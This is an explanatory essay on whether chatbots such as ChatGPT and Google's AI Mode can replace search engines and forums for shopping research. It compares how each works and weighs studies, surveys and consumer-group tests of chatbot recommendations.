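# Can Chatbots Replace Search Engines for Consumer Research?

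## How search engines, forums and chatbots answer a shopper's question

Consumer research means finding out, before buying, which products exist, how they differ, what they cost and which suits the buyer. For about two decades people did most of it with a search engine, and many also read forums where owners discuss what they bought. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also been able to ask a chatbot. A chatbot is a conversational program built on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from a huge body of existing text. The chatbots people shop with, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, can usually search the web as well. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT to find, understand and compare products. A year later, it reported in *Introducing Businesses in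 ChatGPT* that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users for all purposes.

A shopper who asks which quiet cordless vacuum suits a small flat has three jobs to do. The first is to learn what matters in the category, for instance that makers state noise in decibels, that a machine can be much louder on its highest setting than on its lowest, and that a flat without a cupboard needs a model that hangs on a wall. The second is to cut dozens of machines down to three or four. The third is to check, before paying, today's price, whether the shop has stock, and whether this exact version includes the wall dock.

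*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) describes much the same path, from interest in a category to a "consideration set" and then to a purchase. The jobs are worth keeping apart because shoppers discover the errors at different times. They see a wrong price at the checkout, but a wrong noise figure only when they first switch the machine on. Even then, a shopper who never learned that noise depends on the setting may not find out what went wrong.

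### Search engines

A search engine keeps an index of web pages and responds to a query by listing the pages it ranks highest. For "quiet cordless vacuum small flat" the shopper would probably see some adverts, a strip of products with prices, and links to buying guides and shops, each with a snippet of a line or two from the page. Spatharioti and colleagues reproduce a results page from Microsoft's Bing in May 2023, where a query about the cargo space of a Jeep brought up adverts, ordinary links and an "instant answer" from one of the linked sites. The shopper then has to open the pages, note the figures and compare them.

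This is slow, but it lets shoppers compare sources. Two guides that disagree about the same vacuum appear on one page, and the publisher's name beside each link gives some hint of whom to trust. However, Spatharioti and colleagues point out that long or complex queries often bring poor results and that search engines have trouble keeping context from one query to the next, so people split the problem into smaller searches. In the search records they examined, people often asked about one feature of one car at a time. A shopper who compared five vacuums on noise, weight and running time this way would need fifteen searches.

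On its Shopping tab, Google lists products from sellers and advertisers who have chosen to appear there, and warns that the results may not include every available product. By default it ranks them by relevance to the search terms, and it may personalise them based on recent activity. A "Sponsored" label means that payment may also have affected the ranking and that Google earns money when someone clicks. Sellers and outside review firms must give Google all their reviews, good and bad, though they may have paid the reviewers. Commercial interests therefore influence what shoppers see on search engines too, and a shopper who compares only these listings lets sellers decide part of the shortlist.

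### Forums

On a forum, people who own the product answer the question. The shopper can post it without rewording it, on Reddit or a household appliance forum, or read threads where others have already asked it. One owner of a cordless vacuum might report that the motor is quiet but the head rattles on tiles. Another might say that the battery faded in its second year, and someone will very likely recommend a small corded model instead. Specification sheets include little of this. Regular members also ask about things like the shopper's floors and pets, which helps the shopper learn what matters in a vacuum. Shoppers who get only a list of links have to work that out themselves.

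Forum replies may take a day or never come. Old threads may praise a vacuum that is no longer on sale, and a forum is close to useless for finding today's price. Most owners have used only one or two vacuums, so they can't rank ten, and those who post may be unusually pleased or unusually annoyed. Readers also have no sure way to tell an owner from a seller.

Forum posts also reach shoppers indirectly. In its guide for website owners, Google says its AI features can show what people say about products in blogs, videos and forum discussions. It contrasts first-hand reviews, which add something, with summaries that restate what is already online. A chatbot's answer about vacuums is mostly such a summary, so its quality depends on the sources available to it.

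### Chatbots

A shopper who asks ChatGPT the vacuum question gets one written answer, often with a row of product pictures and prices. Producing that answer takes several steps, and each can introduce a different kind of mistake.

The system first has to turn the shopper's sentence into requirements. "Quiet" might mean the lowest noise figure on the market, or just quiet enough to use at nine in the evening in a flat with thin walls. "Small flat" might mean that storage is limited, or only that a short battery life is enough. *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, an OpenAI help page, says that ChatGPT considers the query along with context such as Memory (details from earlier conversations) and custom instructions (standing preferences the user has written down). Price counts for more if the shopper names a budget; otherwise, other factors may. OpenAI's example of a misread need is a user who has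 said they dislike clowns and may therefore see no clown costumes for their dog, although they might have been open to one. The shopper can correct such a mistake by saying so, but only if they notice it, and the answer doesn't show that a vacuum was left out because of a remark made months ago.

One remedy is for the chatbot to ask the shopper clarifying questions. OpenAI's shopping research feature, launched in November 2025 and built on a version of GPT-5 mini, asks about budget, features and who the product is for. It then spends a few minutes reading the web and writes a buyer's guide. Shoppers can steer the research as it runs by marking products "Not interested" or "More like this". OpenAI's sample prompts include a request for the quietest cordless stick vacuum for a small apartment, so the company evidently considers this question suitable for the feature.

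Next, in a step called retrieval, the system fetches material to answer from. Google describes one common method, "query fan-out", in which the model writes several related queries and runs them at the same time. Google's examples for a question about a lawn full of weeds include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The vacuum question might produce queries about decibel ratings, compact storage and owners' reviews. This saves the shopper most of those fifteen lookups. But if the searches find shops' own descriptions and miss the one site that measured the noise, the model will base its answer on those descriptions, and the answer may read just as well as one based on the measurements.

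ChatGPT draws on product feeds as well as web pages. A product feed is a structured file of prices, stock and specifications that a merchant or data provider supplies to a search engine or chatbot. In March 2026, OpenAI extended its Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for sharing such data, to product discovery, according to its *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). The company named Target, Best Buy and The Home Depot among the retailers already connected. Merchants on Shopify are included automatically. Retailers can also upload feeds themselves, and ChatGPT may use them in its answers, according to OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT*.

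OpenAI has not published how much of ChatGPT's shopping advice comes from product feeds and how much from the open web. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (2026) cautiously reports an estimate from Profound, a firm that tracks how brands appear in chatbots. Profound runs its customers' prompts on ChatGPT every day and uses network logs to label each recommended product by source. Its report, *ChatGPT 5.6 has transformed Shopping mode*, says that nearly all of the products came from web search at the start of 2026. On 10 July, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the share from feeds rose from 8.26% to 61.54%, and by early September it was about 65%. The number of distinct merchants also fell from 13,524 to 10,607, while the ten largest merchants' share of references rose from 22.5% to 41.8%.

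Brands pay to track these prompts, which do not come from real shoppers' sessions, and OpenAI has not confirmed that the new model caused the change. But a one-day jump of that size across one firm's steady stream of prompts is hard to attribute to chance. If the pattern holds more widely, a good vacuum from a shop without a feed is now less likely to reach the shortlist.

Feeds also go out of date. OpenAI says there may be a delay before ChatGPT shows a change to a merchant's price or shipping terms. Google Shopping has a similar delay because it also relies on feeds, so a chatbot is no worse in this respect than the product strip in a search engine, though both are less up to date than the shop's own page. The price in ChatGPT's initial response is typically that of the first merchant listed, which may not be the lowest.

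The model then combines all this with what it learned in training. According to OpenAI, the model considers structured metadata (such as price and description) and other third-party content, the response it generates before considering any new search results, and OpenAI's safety standards and product policies, which presumably matter little for a vacuum cleaner. OpenAI says that some factors weigh more than others depending on the need, but it gives no weights. The model's prior response seems likely to favour older machines that people were already writing about when OpenAI gathered the training text, though nobody outside the company can say how strongly.

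A chatbot can attribute facts about one product to another, or to the same product in a different state. Spatharioti and colleagues deliberately included such a case in their experiment. Participants had to choose between two cars by cargo space relative to length, with the seats folded down. For the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, the researchers' tool, which ran on the now very old GPT-3.5 model, tended to give the figure with the seats up, which made the car with more room appear to have less. A chatbot could similarly confuse a vacuum's noise at low power with its noise at full power, or two versions of a product that share a name but have different batteries. ChatGPT also generates simplified product titles, because merchants describe the same item in different ways. This makes a list easier to read but could remove the suffix that distinguishes one version from another.

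The chatbot writes its answer last, and unsupported sentences can slip in at this step. A claim is grounded if a source that the system retrieved supports it. A hallucination is a statement that is false or has no basis in any source the system had. "Quiet enough to use while a baby sleeps" might come from an owner's review, come from a maker's slogan or have no source, and it would look the same on the screen in each case. A citation, which is a link shown with the answer as the source of what it says, is meant to address this problem. It helps if the shopper opens the link and the page supports the sentence.

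ChatGPT may put labels such as "Budget-friendly" or "Most popular" on product images. OpenAI states that the model generates these labels from the information available to it, and that they are not guarantees or verified statements. "Budget-friendly" might mean only that reviewers often mention good value. A shopper used to the badges in online shops could easily assume that "Most popular" is based on sales. The model also writes the review summaries, using reviews from public websites, and OpenAI does not verify the reviews or the ratings.

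When the shopper selects a product, ChatGPT may list several merchants that sell it, ranked by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or main seller. OpenAI says that ChatGPT selects products independently, that adverts appear separately from these results and that its partnerships do not influence them. It tells people to confirm with the merchant, before buying, the final price including taxes and shipping, the availability of the size or colour, and the return and warranty terms. This advice leaves most of the fact-checking to the shopper, and it is in tension with the company's remark in November 2025 that an ordinary ChatGPT response is all one needs to check a price or confirm a feature.

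### Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google offers both a list of links and a written answer. An AI Overview is an AI-written summary that Google places above its search results when its systems predict that one would be especially helpful. AI Mode is a fuller, conversational version in which the shopper can ask follow-up questions. Both write answers from pages in Google's ordinary search index and link to pages that support them, so a page that Google hasn't indexed cannot appear. Google says that AI Mode also splits a question into subtopics, and that it may give a set of links instead when it has too little confidence in its answer. With the user's permission, AI Mode personalises answers using past searches, Maps activity, Gmail and Google Photos, so it too can misread a shopper's need.

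Google has a product database called the Shopping Graph. Brands, retailers and other content providers send it names, descriptions, prices, images and reviews. Google's *Sources of shopping info* says that the same data may be used in search results, adverts and AI features, and that the ranked lists in AI Overviews are not sponsored. Google's *Shop with AI Mode* put the database at more than 50 billion listings, with over 2 billion refreshed every hour. That is about one in 25, so many listings must be some hours old at any given moment, though Google may well refresh the busiest ones first. AI Mode can compare products in a table that includes points from reviews. Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* gives the example of how a moisturiser feels on the skin; for a vacuum, the table might include the pitch of the motor.

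Google's AI Mode and its ordinary search can show different products even though they share a database. Productrise, which sells tracking of Google Shopping results, ran the same product searches in both during August 2026, in the United States and Britain. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Prices Differ From Product Carousel For Same Items* reports that AI Mode showed 3.9 products on average, while the "Popular products" strip in ordinary search showed 27.8. Only 1.28% of the products in the strip also appeared in AI Mode on the same day. AI Mode's shorter list could have covered at most about 14% of the strip, but the overlap is still very low. When a product did appear in both, the first seller listed was different about half the time. Google replied that it had not verified the figures and that both displays draw on the Shopping Graph. The searches centred on products that Productrise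 monitors, so the results may not carry over to a loose question like the one about the vacuum. They do suggest that a shopper who looks for candidates in AI Mode can end up with quite different machines from one who uses the product strip.

Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information in more than one place and to ask the question in several ways. Users cannot switch the feature off, but after a search they can select the Web filter to see only text links.

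## The case that chatbots do consumer research better

The argument for shopping by chatbot is older than ChatGPT. In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and colleagues at Google (2021) wrote that people with a question want to talk to an expert, but usually turn to a search engine, which points them to documents that may contain the answer. In their view, search engines return ranked lists because they can't answer the question themselves, and choosing among the possible answers places a "rather significant cognitive burden" on the user.

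"Rethinking Search: Making Domain Experts out of Dilettantes" proposed one large model to replace the usual sequence of indexing pages, retrieving candidates and ranking them. The model would write a single answer from many documents and cite evidence for each claim, as a good Wikipedia article does. The paper used "domain expert" to mean only that the answers would be as good as an expert's, whether or not the system understood anything. It called the language models of 2021 "dilettantes" because they hallucinated and could not point to the documents behind a statement.

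The paper names online shopping as a case where pointing people to items is appropriate, but that exception is for transactions, where someone knows roughly what they want and needs a place to buy it. A person who wonders why one cordless vacuum is so much louder than another has what the paper calls an informational need, and the argument applies to needs of that kind. Most consumer research is informational, at least until the shopper is ready to buy.

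The index did not disappear either. Today's chatbots still retrieve web pages, so they can cite sources, which the models of 2021 could not do. But they also depend on much the same web as a search engine, including its bad pages.

### OpenAI's argument for shopping research

OpenAI made this case when it launched its shopping research product in November 2025. Shoppers describe what they want "instead of sifting through dozens of sites", and get a guide that the company says would normally take "a lot of comparing, reading, and checking on your own". One of its sample requests combines about eight requirements for a pushchair: it should be light, compact and easy to fold, have a good recline and canopy, cope with city pavements and some rougher ground, and sell for a mid-range price or slightly above.

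The argument is that shoppers have several requirements at once, but a search engine handles them one product and one feature at a time. Combining the results takes so long that people stop early and choose from what they have seen. A tool that reads far more pages than a person can, and checks every candidate against every requirement, should therefore choose better.

Shoppers have compound needs but seldom type them all out. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 2,528 real requests for buying advice from public logs of chatbot conversations and put 117 of them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. The median request was eight words long, though the true median is probably higher because the researchers had removed very specific requests beforehand. Still, eight words can't convey eight requirements, and a chatbot that takes them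 literally has no more information about the shopper's needs than a search engine would.

This is why OpenAI emphasizes clarifying questions. In the same test, run in September 2026 on the versions available without logging in, 82% of ChatGPT's product recommendations came with a question to narrow the choice, as did 94% of Gemini's and 97% of those in AI Overviews. But these answers already named products, so the questions help only users who stay to answer them. A good shop assistant would ask before recommending anything, and OpenAI's shopping research also starts with questions.

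The records that Spatharioti and colleagues examined give some support to the premise about search engines, since people often looked up one feature of one car at a time. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), which reports an experiment with live events, adds a reason: conventional search tools make people express their preferences through preset filters, while a conversation can take in preferences that have no filter. For example, a shop may let people filter vacuums by weight and price, but probably not by whether the noise will upset a nervous cat.

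However, shoppers who use a search engine can start from buying guides. A search for "best cordless vacuum" finds pages that compare ten machines on several features. A chatbot has the advantage mainly when the shopper's combination of needs is unusual or the guides are bad.

The claim that chatbots save time has experimental support. Participants in Spatharioti and colleagues' study decided faster with a chatbot than with a search engine, though that doesn't mean they decided better.

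The argument mostly assumes that reading more leads to choosing better. If ten pages copy the same noise figure from the manufacturer, a chatbot that reads all ten has no more evidence about noise than a shopper who reads one. OpenAI tested its model on its own set of difficult requests with many constraints, such as price, colour and material, and counted the share of recommended products that met them. This is a sensible measure of whether the model follows instructions, but a vacuum can meet every stated requirement and still break in its second year. OpenAI also says only that the model cites product details more accurately than the company's other models, which doesn't show how it compares with a patient person using a search engine.

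### The complaint about search results

Many people complain that online buying guides are poor, which would strengthen the case for chatbots if true. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tested this complaint in *Is Google Getting Worse?* by running 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils" on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They saved the top 20 results for each query in August 2022, then about every two weeks from late October 2022 to September 2023. They used ChatNoir as a baseline. It is a simple research search engine that runs on a fixed collection of popular web pages, and website owners have little reason to tailor their pages to it.

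The researchers focused mainly on affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when readers follow them to a shop. A site that depends on commissions needs to rank high, and may find it cheaper to optimise its pages for search engines than to test products. Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages that Startpage returned, 41% of DuckDuckGo's and 42% of Bing's, compared with 18% of ChatNoir's and 2.35% of the whole collection.

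The 2.35% figure exaggerates the contrast because most pages in the collection have nothing to do with product reviews. ChatNoir's 18% is a fairer comparison, but part of that gap exists because the commercial engines were better at finding reviews. The researchers' automatic classification counted 54% of Startpage's results as reviews, compared with 39% of ChatNoir's.

Pages near the top of the results had more affiliate links. The correlation between a page's position and its number of links was −0.99, but this was calculated from 20 averages, one for each position. In Google's results, pages had about one more link for every five places higher they ranked, but the researchers could not predict a single page's position from its number of links.

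Higher-ranked pages were also longer, easier to read and more repetitive, and reviews with affiliate links had the least varied vocabulary. This is probably not as strong a sign of low quality as Bevendorff and colleagues suggest. They measured variety mainly as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which falls as almost any text gets longer. They also did not check whether the recommended products were any good.

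The researchers' classification of the most common websites is more damning. Of the 45 they classified for Startpage, they judged only one to be an authentic review site that tests products. Fourteen were magazines or newspapers that also publish reviews, seven were "review farms" that produce low-effort lists, and four were spam. Most of the rest were shops. On DuckDuckGo, 31% were spam. These classifications are subjective, and the two people who made them agreed only about three-quarters of the time, but they settled disagreements in the website's favour.

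The year's data suggest that Google improved a little. Its ranking updates removed spam sites, though usually only temporarily, and its results contained somewhat less affiliate spam by the end of the year. Bing cut the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Vocabulary became less varied on every engine throughout the year. The study supports the complaint that product searches return a lot of commercial filler, but gives little support to the stronger claim that the results are getting worse.

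More recently, *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) followed other kinds of queries from October 2023 and found that three core updates and two spam updates made no large difference to the average quality of the websites Google returned. But only 35.7% of the pages that Google returned for a query in October 2023 still appeared in March 2024.

Many shoppers search on Amazon instead. Dash, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Sponsored is the New Organic*, simulated 4,800 searches there in four countries. Sponsored products made up about a quarter of the 2.6 million results. Some appeared above the best unsponsored result even though Amazon itself ranked them below 100th. In most cases, the top sponsored products cost more and were of lower quality than the top unsponsored ones. This is better evidence against search than word counts, because it concerns the products themselves.

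Repeating Bevendorff and colleagues' study today would be harder. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports that since September 2026 Google has shown altered pages to programs it suspects of tracking rankings, replacing the tracked websites with forums and social media. Ahrefs, which sells search data, estimates that this affects 5% to 20% of the pages collected, depending on the provider. If the reports are right, a researcher who collects results automatically could save thousands that shoppers never saw.

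Google accepts that spam is a problem and says it is fighting it. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* defends the company's anti-spam policy against a European Commission investigation. "Parasite SEO" means placing commercial pages on a respected website to borrow its ranking. Bevendorff and colleagues noticed a similar business model among magazines, which keep a separate section of low-quality reviews to support the rest of the publication.

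Bad search results help the case for chatbots only if chatbots use better sources. OpenAI says it trained its shopping research feature to read trusted sites and avoid "low-quality or spammy" ones. The feature may well do so more strictly than a ranking algorithm, because a model can read a whole page and detect that it contains no product test. But that is a prediction, and sellers are already adapting through generative engine optimization, which means writing web content so that chatbots will recommend a product.

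### Fake reviews and forums

Shoppers also read customer reviews, which sellers can fake. Bevendorff and colleagues studied editorial pages and left customer reviews in shops to other researchers, so this part of the argument rests mostly on reasoning, not on their figures. Suppose a vacuum has 4,000 reviews. A person reads perhaps ten, probably the ones at the top, so a seller only needs to plant a few there. A program could read all 4,000 and notice that 200 of them share a phrase or arrived in the same week.

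OpenAI does not verify the reviews that ChatGPT summarises. A summary may make fake reviews harder to spot, because it removes the clumsy wording and suspicious dates that might have warned a careful reader.

Metzler and colleagues point out that people on forums such as Quora and Yahoo! Answers have answered only a small fraction of all possible questions, and that the answers come from good and bad sources alike. A chatbot will respond to a question about a parquet floor, a long-haired dog and a budget of £200 even if no owner has ever posted about that combination. It can also combine the experience of thirty owners who each know one machine. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, OpenAI and Google both have agreements that give them real-time access to Reddit data, so their chatbots are not limited to the threads in their training text.

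Pooling threads doesn't solve every problem. If no owner has tried the vacuum on parquet, the chatbot's answer is an inference, even if it sounds like experience. Old threads can still mislead unless the system checks their dates. Pooling thirty threads dilutes one planted post, but not a covert promotional campaign that reaches most of them. A reader of the summary also can't click on a username and find that an enthusiastic owner has never written about anything else.

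### How many people use chatbots for this

Chatbots' popularity shows how far shoppers accept the argument, though it doesn't prove that chatbots give better advice. The best usage figure comes from a 2025 study of ChatGPT's own records by Chatterji and colleagues, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call the largest published measurement of ChatGPT usage. It found that requests for product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of conversations. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, the sample was about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025, when information-seeking of all kinds rose from 14% to 24% of use.

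By July 2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. If 2% of messages were about what to buy, as with conversations, that was some 50 million a day. The true number may have been higher, because the researchers gave each message only one of 24 topics, and a question about which face cream to buy could have been counted as beauty advice.

Survey figures are much larger because they count anyone who has ever done something. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the most careful of these surveys, polled 5,119 American adults in February 2026. It found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 42% use them to search for information. Six in ten read the AI summaries above search results. Pew does not report shopping separately.

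EMARKETER's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see* cites a survey of 1,035 American adults by Envision Horizons from the same month. In that survey, 63.1% said they had used AI for product research, up from 49% a year earlier. This is higher than Pew's figure for chatbot use of any kind. Some respondents were presumably counting AI Overviews or Amazon's shopping assistant, and the two samples may also differ.

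Chatbots do far less well as people's preferred starting point. PPC Land (2026) reports a survey of 1,295 Americans, updated in May, in which 57% chose Google, 29% Amazon, 7% ChatGPT and 5% Reddit. Smarty Marketing, the firm behind the survey, sells search engine optimisation and so has an interest in Google seeming important, but EMARKETER's figures for Google and Amazon are similar, at 49% and 34%.

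Forecasts for the 2026 holidays disagree even more:

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National Retail Federation | Plan to use AI to help with holiday purchases | 49% |
| YouGov | Plan to use AI for Black Friday and Cyber Monday | 34% of holiday shoppers |
| Bank of America | Do not plan to use AI for holiday shopping | 72% |

The federation's figure comes from *Retail chief calls AI ‘magic’ as shoppers turn to chatbots* (Bennett, 2026), and YouGov's comes from *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (KPRC AM 950, 2026), which also reports that 56% worry about outdated information. Different wording may explain much of the gap between the surveys. It cannot explain why Bank of America's figure rose from 49% in 2025, because the bank asked the same question both times (Sataua, 2026, *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*). Among those who don't plan to use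 AI, 42% gave personal or ethical reasons and 37% said that it makes gifts less personal, while only 26% distrusted its recommendations. People shopping for themselves may feel differently.

Records of what people do are more useful than their stated plans, and these records indicate that chatbots influence which products people shortlist. *Straight to the Product*, by Iannelli and Ai (2026) of the company Scrunch AI, linked people's chatbot conversations to their later visits to twenty large online retailers between February and October 2026. The main part of the study, from July, covered answers that named a specific product to someone who had not visited the retailer's site for a week. About 2% of these answers were followed by a visit to that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02% in the same person's earlier weeks.

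Chatbots have not replaced the search engine, though. People ran about as many searches on the day of a recommendation as they usually did, and 54% of their visits to the shop followed a web search. When a search came just before the first visit, it included the recommended product's name 28% of the time, which suggests that those shoppers already had a product in mind and wanted to find its page. Once there, people looked at other products slightly more often than usual. Iannelli and Ai do not disclose the size of their panel. They could see visits but not purchases, so the study cannot show whether anyone bought a better product.

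## The case for search and forums, and the case for using both

Critics of chatbots think people who search only for a product a chatbot has recommended skip the most useful part of searching, which is looking through the options. Chirag Shah, who studies how people look for information, and Emily Bender, a linguist, both at the University of Washington, made this argument in *Situating Search* (2022), eight months before ChatGPT came out. They were responding to Metzler and colleagues and to two language-model systems that Google had announced in 2021.

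Shah and Bender's technical objection is that a language model learns which words tend to occur together, so it can't reason about quantities or dates and will sometimes produce falsehoods. This objection is weaker now, because chatbots look things up before they answer and current models are far better at arithmetic than those of 2021. Shah and Bender put more weight on their other objection, which doesn't depend on how good the model is. They argue that even a correct answer can deprive people of things they would have gained by searching.

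### What a single answer leaves out

Shah and Bender give the example of someone who needs a new mattress but has little idea what one should cost or which features matter. This person can't yet say what they want, but they can look through a shop's listings, learn how mattresses differ and recognise a good option when they see it. If they ask a chatbot for the best mattress, they get a recommendation before forming any criteria of their own.

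Another example is someone who wants a TV stand and can already filter a shop's listings by price, size and rating. A shopper can also give a chatbot a width and a budget in one sentence, so Shah and Bender's expectation that filtering would be cumbersome in a conversation now seems wrong. Choosing a mattress this way is harder. Clarifying questions help, but they cover only the criteria that the system asks about.

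A list of links also shows where information comes from. Shah and Bender imagine an American who asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse, unaware that each line serves only the patients of a particular hospital or insurer. Search results would show the names of those organisations, so the person might realise that it matters which one they call. A chatbot might give just one number. According to the University of Washington, a friend of Bender's waited a long time on hold, only to reach a nurse who could not help because the friend had the wrong medical plan. Shoppers rely on similar cues. A British reader who sees prices in dollars in an American site's vacuum guide can tell that the charger may not fit.

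Shah and Bender add that an answer can sound final and can accept a mistaken assumption in the question. In 2021, Google answered "Kannada" when asked for the ugliest language in India, though a sensible reply would have challenged the question. A shopper who asks which cordless vacuum cleans as well as a corded one also assumes that one exists, which may be false. Forum members often object to such assumptions. A chatbot can too, but when it doesn't, its tone gives little warning that the assumption may be wrong.

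In *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), Shah and Bender argue that people have the most control when they go directly to a source, less when a search engine ranks the sources for them, and least when a system writes the answer. They also defend some "friction", meaning effort that gives people a chance to learn and to question what they find. A shopper who opens five pages about vacuums may learn, without having asked, that noise depends on the power setting.

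In October 2021, Google showed a summary of a University of Utah page about seizures that listed things people should not do. The summary included the list but left out the words "Do not", which anyone who opened the page would have seen.

Neither paper tests whether people who compare sources buy better products. One study that Shah and Bender cite in 2024 supports the case for chatbots. In it, 89 adults looked for health information, including a clinical trial that met certain criteria. Among those who found health information hard to understand, 33% found a suitable trial with the help of a conversational program, while none did with the search engine alone. People learn from the effort of comparing sources only if they persist, and some shoppers will give up after two pages. Those who do persist may find less variety than Shah and Bender assume, since Bevendorff and colleagues found so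 many commercial pages in the results.

The argument is stronger for forums. Shah and Bender note that a chatbot can adapt its wording to a person's circumstances, but that this is very different from connecting them with people who have had similar experiences. On a forum, a shopper can ask the owner of a three-year-old vacuum how long the battery lasts now, while a chatbot can only report what owners have already written.

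### The case for hands-on testing

Organisations that test products argue instead that good advice requires someone to have used the product, and a chatbot has not. CHOICE, an Australian consumer organisation, buys everything it reviews. It tests robot vacuums by measuring how much real pet hair they remove from carpet.

CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* compares such results with recommendations that the free versions of ChatGPT and Meta AI gave in October 2024. ChatGPT "highly recommended" Samsung's A$1,699 Jet Bot AI+ robot vacuum and said it had strong suction. In CHOICE's tests, the vacuum scored 33% for cleaning carpets and 25% for picking up pet hair, the equal second-worst result in the review. The claim about suction may well have been true, but a chatbot can get a specification right and still give bad advice, because the specification doesn't show how well the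 machine cleans. Morgan's *AI told us to buy these 8 products* similarly found that ChatGPT had recommended a cordless vacuum that the British consumer organisation Which? rated 36% and labelled "Don't Buy".

CHOICE picked the five most dubious recommendations, so its article doesn't show how often chatbots choose badly. CHOICE also says the chatbots sometimes suggested good products. The models it used are now two years old, and a newer one might do better by finding more test results. But it could not test products itself, and testers keep many of their results for paying members.

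In June 2026, a writer for the technology magazine Stuff found that one chatbot presented the opinions of random YouTubers as highly authoritative, and that others hid their sources. The writer complained that shoppers can't tell whether they are reading an average of reviews, marketing copy or coordinated hype. A laboratory score at least comes from a known organisation with a published method.

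Tests have limits too. No laboratory can test every vacuum on sale, and few can run one for three years before publishing. Testers also disagree. CHOICE judged that a Stokke bassinet recommended by Meta AI posed a suffocation risk. Stokke had the mattress retested at an accredited laboratory, where it passed, but CHOICE stood by its result. A parent who read only one of these verdicts would face the problem Shah and Bender see in a chatbot's answer.

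Testers also have a financial interest in this argument. Consumer Reports' *Why are we experimenting with generative AI* acknowledges that the American organisation depends on web traffic to sell memberships, and Which? earns commission when readers follow its links to shops. This is a reason to be wary of their general statements about chatbots, but it doesn't change test results such as how well the Samsung picked up hair.

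### Can better design answer these objections?

Defenders of chatbots can reply that an answer can show its sources. Metzler and colleagues wanted answers to include citations and a fair range of views. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that when Which? criticised several chatbots, OpenAI and Microsoft replied that people could follow the links and check for themselves.

In May 2026, Google announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that its AI answers would have more links beside the relevant text. The answers can also quote forum posts and name the community, with a link to the full discussion. An answer about a vacuum could quote an owner who says that the head rattles on tiles. PPC Land's *Google adds 5 outbound link features to AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026) describes a new section, "explore new angles", at the end of many answers.

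This would restore some of what Shah and Bender say is missing. In 2022 they argued that people need to know how much support each opinion has, and from what kind of source, not just that opinions differ. "Some owners find it noisy" could mean two owners out of 300 or half of them. In 2024 they conceded that showing the source documents somewhat reduces the risk of misleading people. But they suspected that an appealing summary discourages people from opening the documents, and they called for studies of how often people do.

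Shoppers may not have to choose between a chatbot and hands-on tests. Consumer Reports' chatbot, AskCR, answers from the work of the organisation's testers and journalists and cites its sources. Consumer Reports' *Making Conversation* says that more than 200,000 people used AskCR during a ten-month trial, after which the organisation released it to its digital members. The announcement gives no accuracy figures, and AskCR can't offer test results for a vacuum that Consumer Reports hasn't tested.

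### Using a chatbot first and checking afterwards

Many advisers recommend using a chatbot to explore a category and draw up a shortlist, then confirming the facts with other sources. Consumer Reports' *Can You Use AI to Help You Buy a Car?* sets out this view most clearly. Its reporter, Keith Barry, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for the most reliable three-row SUV when 2026 models were on sale. The chatbots almost always included the Toyota Grand Highlander Hybrid, which is very reliable, and explained the choice well.

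The chatbots did worse on details. All three mixed up model years, and ChatGPT recommended a 2026 Cadillac XT6, although Cadillac had dropped the model in the United States in 2025. They also treated as common some faults that owners had mentioned on Reddit but that Consumer Reports' surveys showed were fairly rare. Tracy Anderman, the organisation's head of fact-checking, compares a chatbot to a friend of a friend at a party, who is interesting to talk to but no basis for spending tens of thousands of dollars. She advises people to check with other experts and then take a test drive.

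Barry also suggests letting the chatbot interview the shopper about their needs. One woman who did this bought a car she hadn't considered before and was very happy with it. Her business partner teaches courses on AI, so this anecdote comes from a sympathetic source and is weak evidence.

Others give similar advice about prices. Morris (2025), in *Is AI the future of Black Friday shopping*, says a chatbot can quickly rule out some options, but shoppers should confirm the price on the retailer's site. AARP, the American organisation for older people, calls ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity "top-notch" in *How to Save on Shopping with Artificial Intelligence* and suggests double-checking their results on Google Shopping. Google Shopping is a weaker check than the retailer's site, because it and ChatGPT both use product feeds and could show the same outdated price.

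The best source depends on what the shopper wants to check. A shopper can confirm the price and stock on the retailer's page, and should be able to confirm the weight on the maker's. A tester is a better source than the maker on how well a vacuum cleans a carpet, because the maker wants to sell it. To learn how it holds up after three years, the shopper needs reports from owners.

However, checking a shortlist doesn't reveal what is missing from it. A shopper could confirm every fact about three vacuums and never learn that a fourth would have suited them better. To find the fourth, they would have to look at a tester's ranking, a shop's full range or a forum before settling on the three.

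Shah and Bender also want people to have several tools and to move easily between them, but they would divide the work in almost the opposite way to Consumer Reports, which is happy for people to explore with a chatbot but distrusts it on particular facts. They accept that a chatbot can help someone find a particular thing they already know about, and they want people to explore with tools that show a range of sources. They fear that people will learn less, which could happen even if every answer were right. Consumer Reports is more worried that shoppers will believe something false, a danger that shrinks as chatbots become more accurate.

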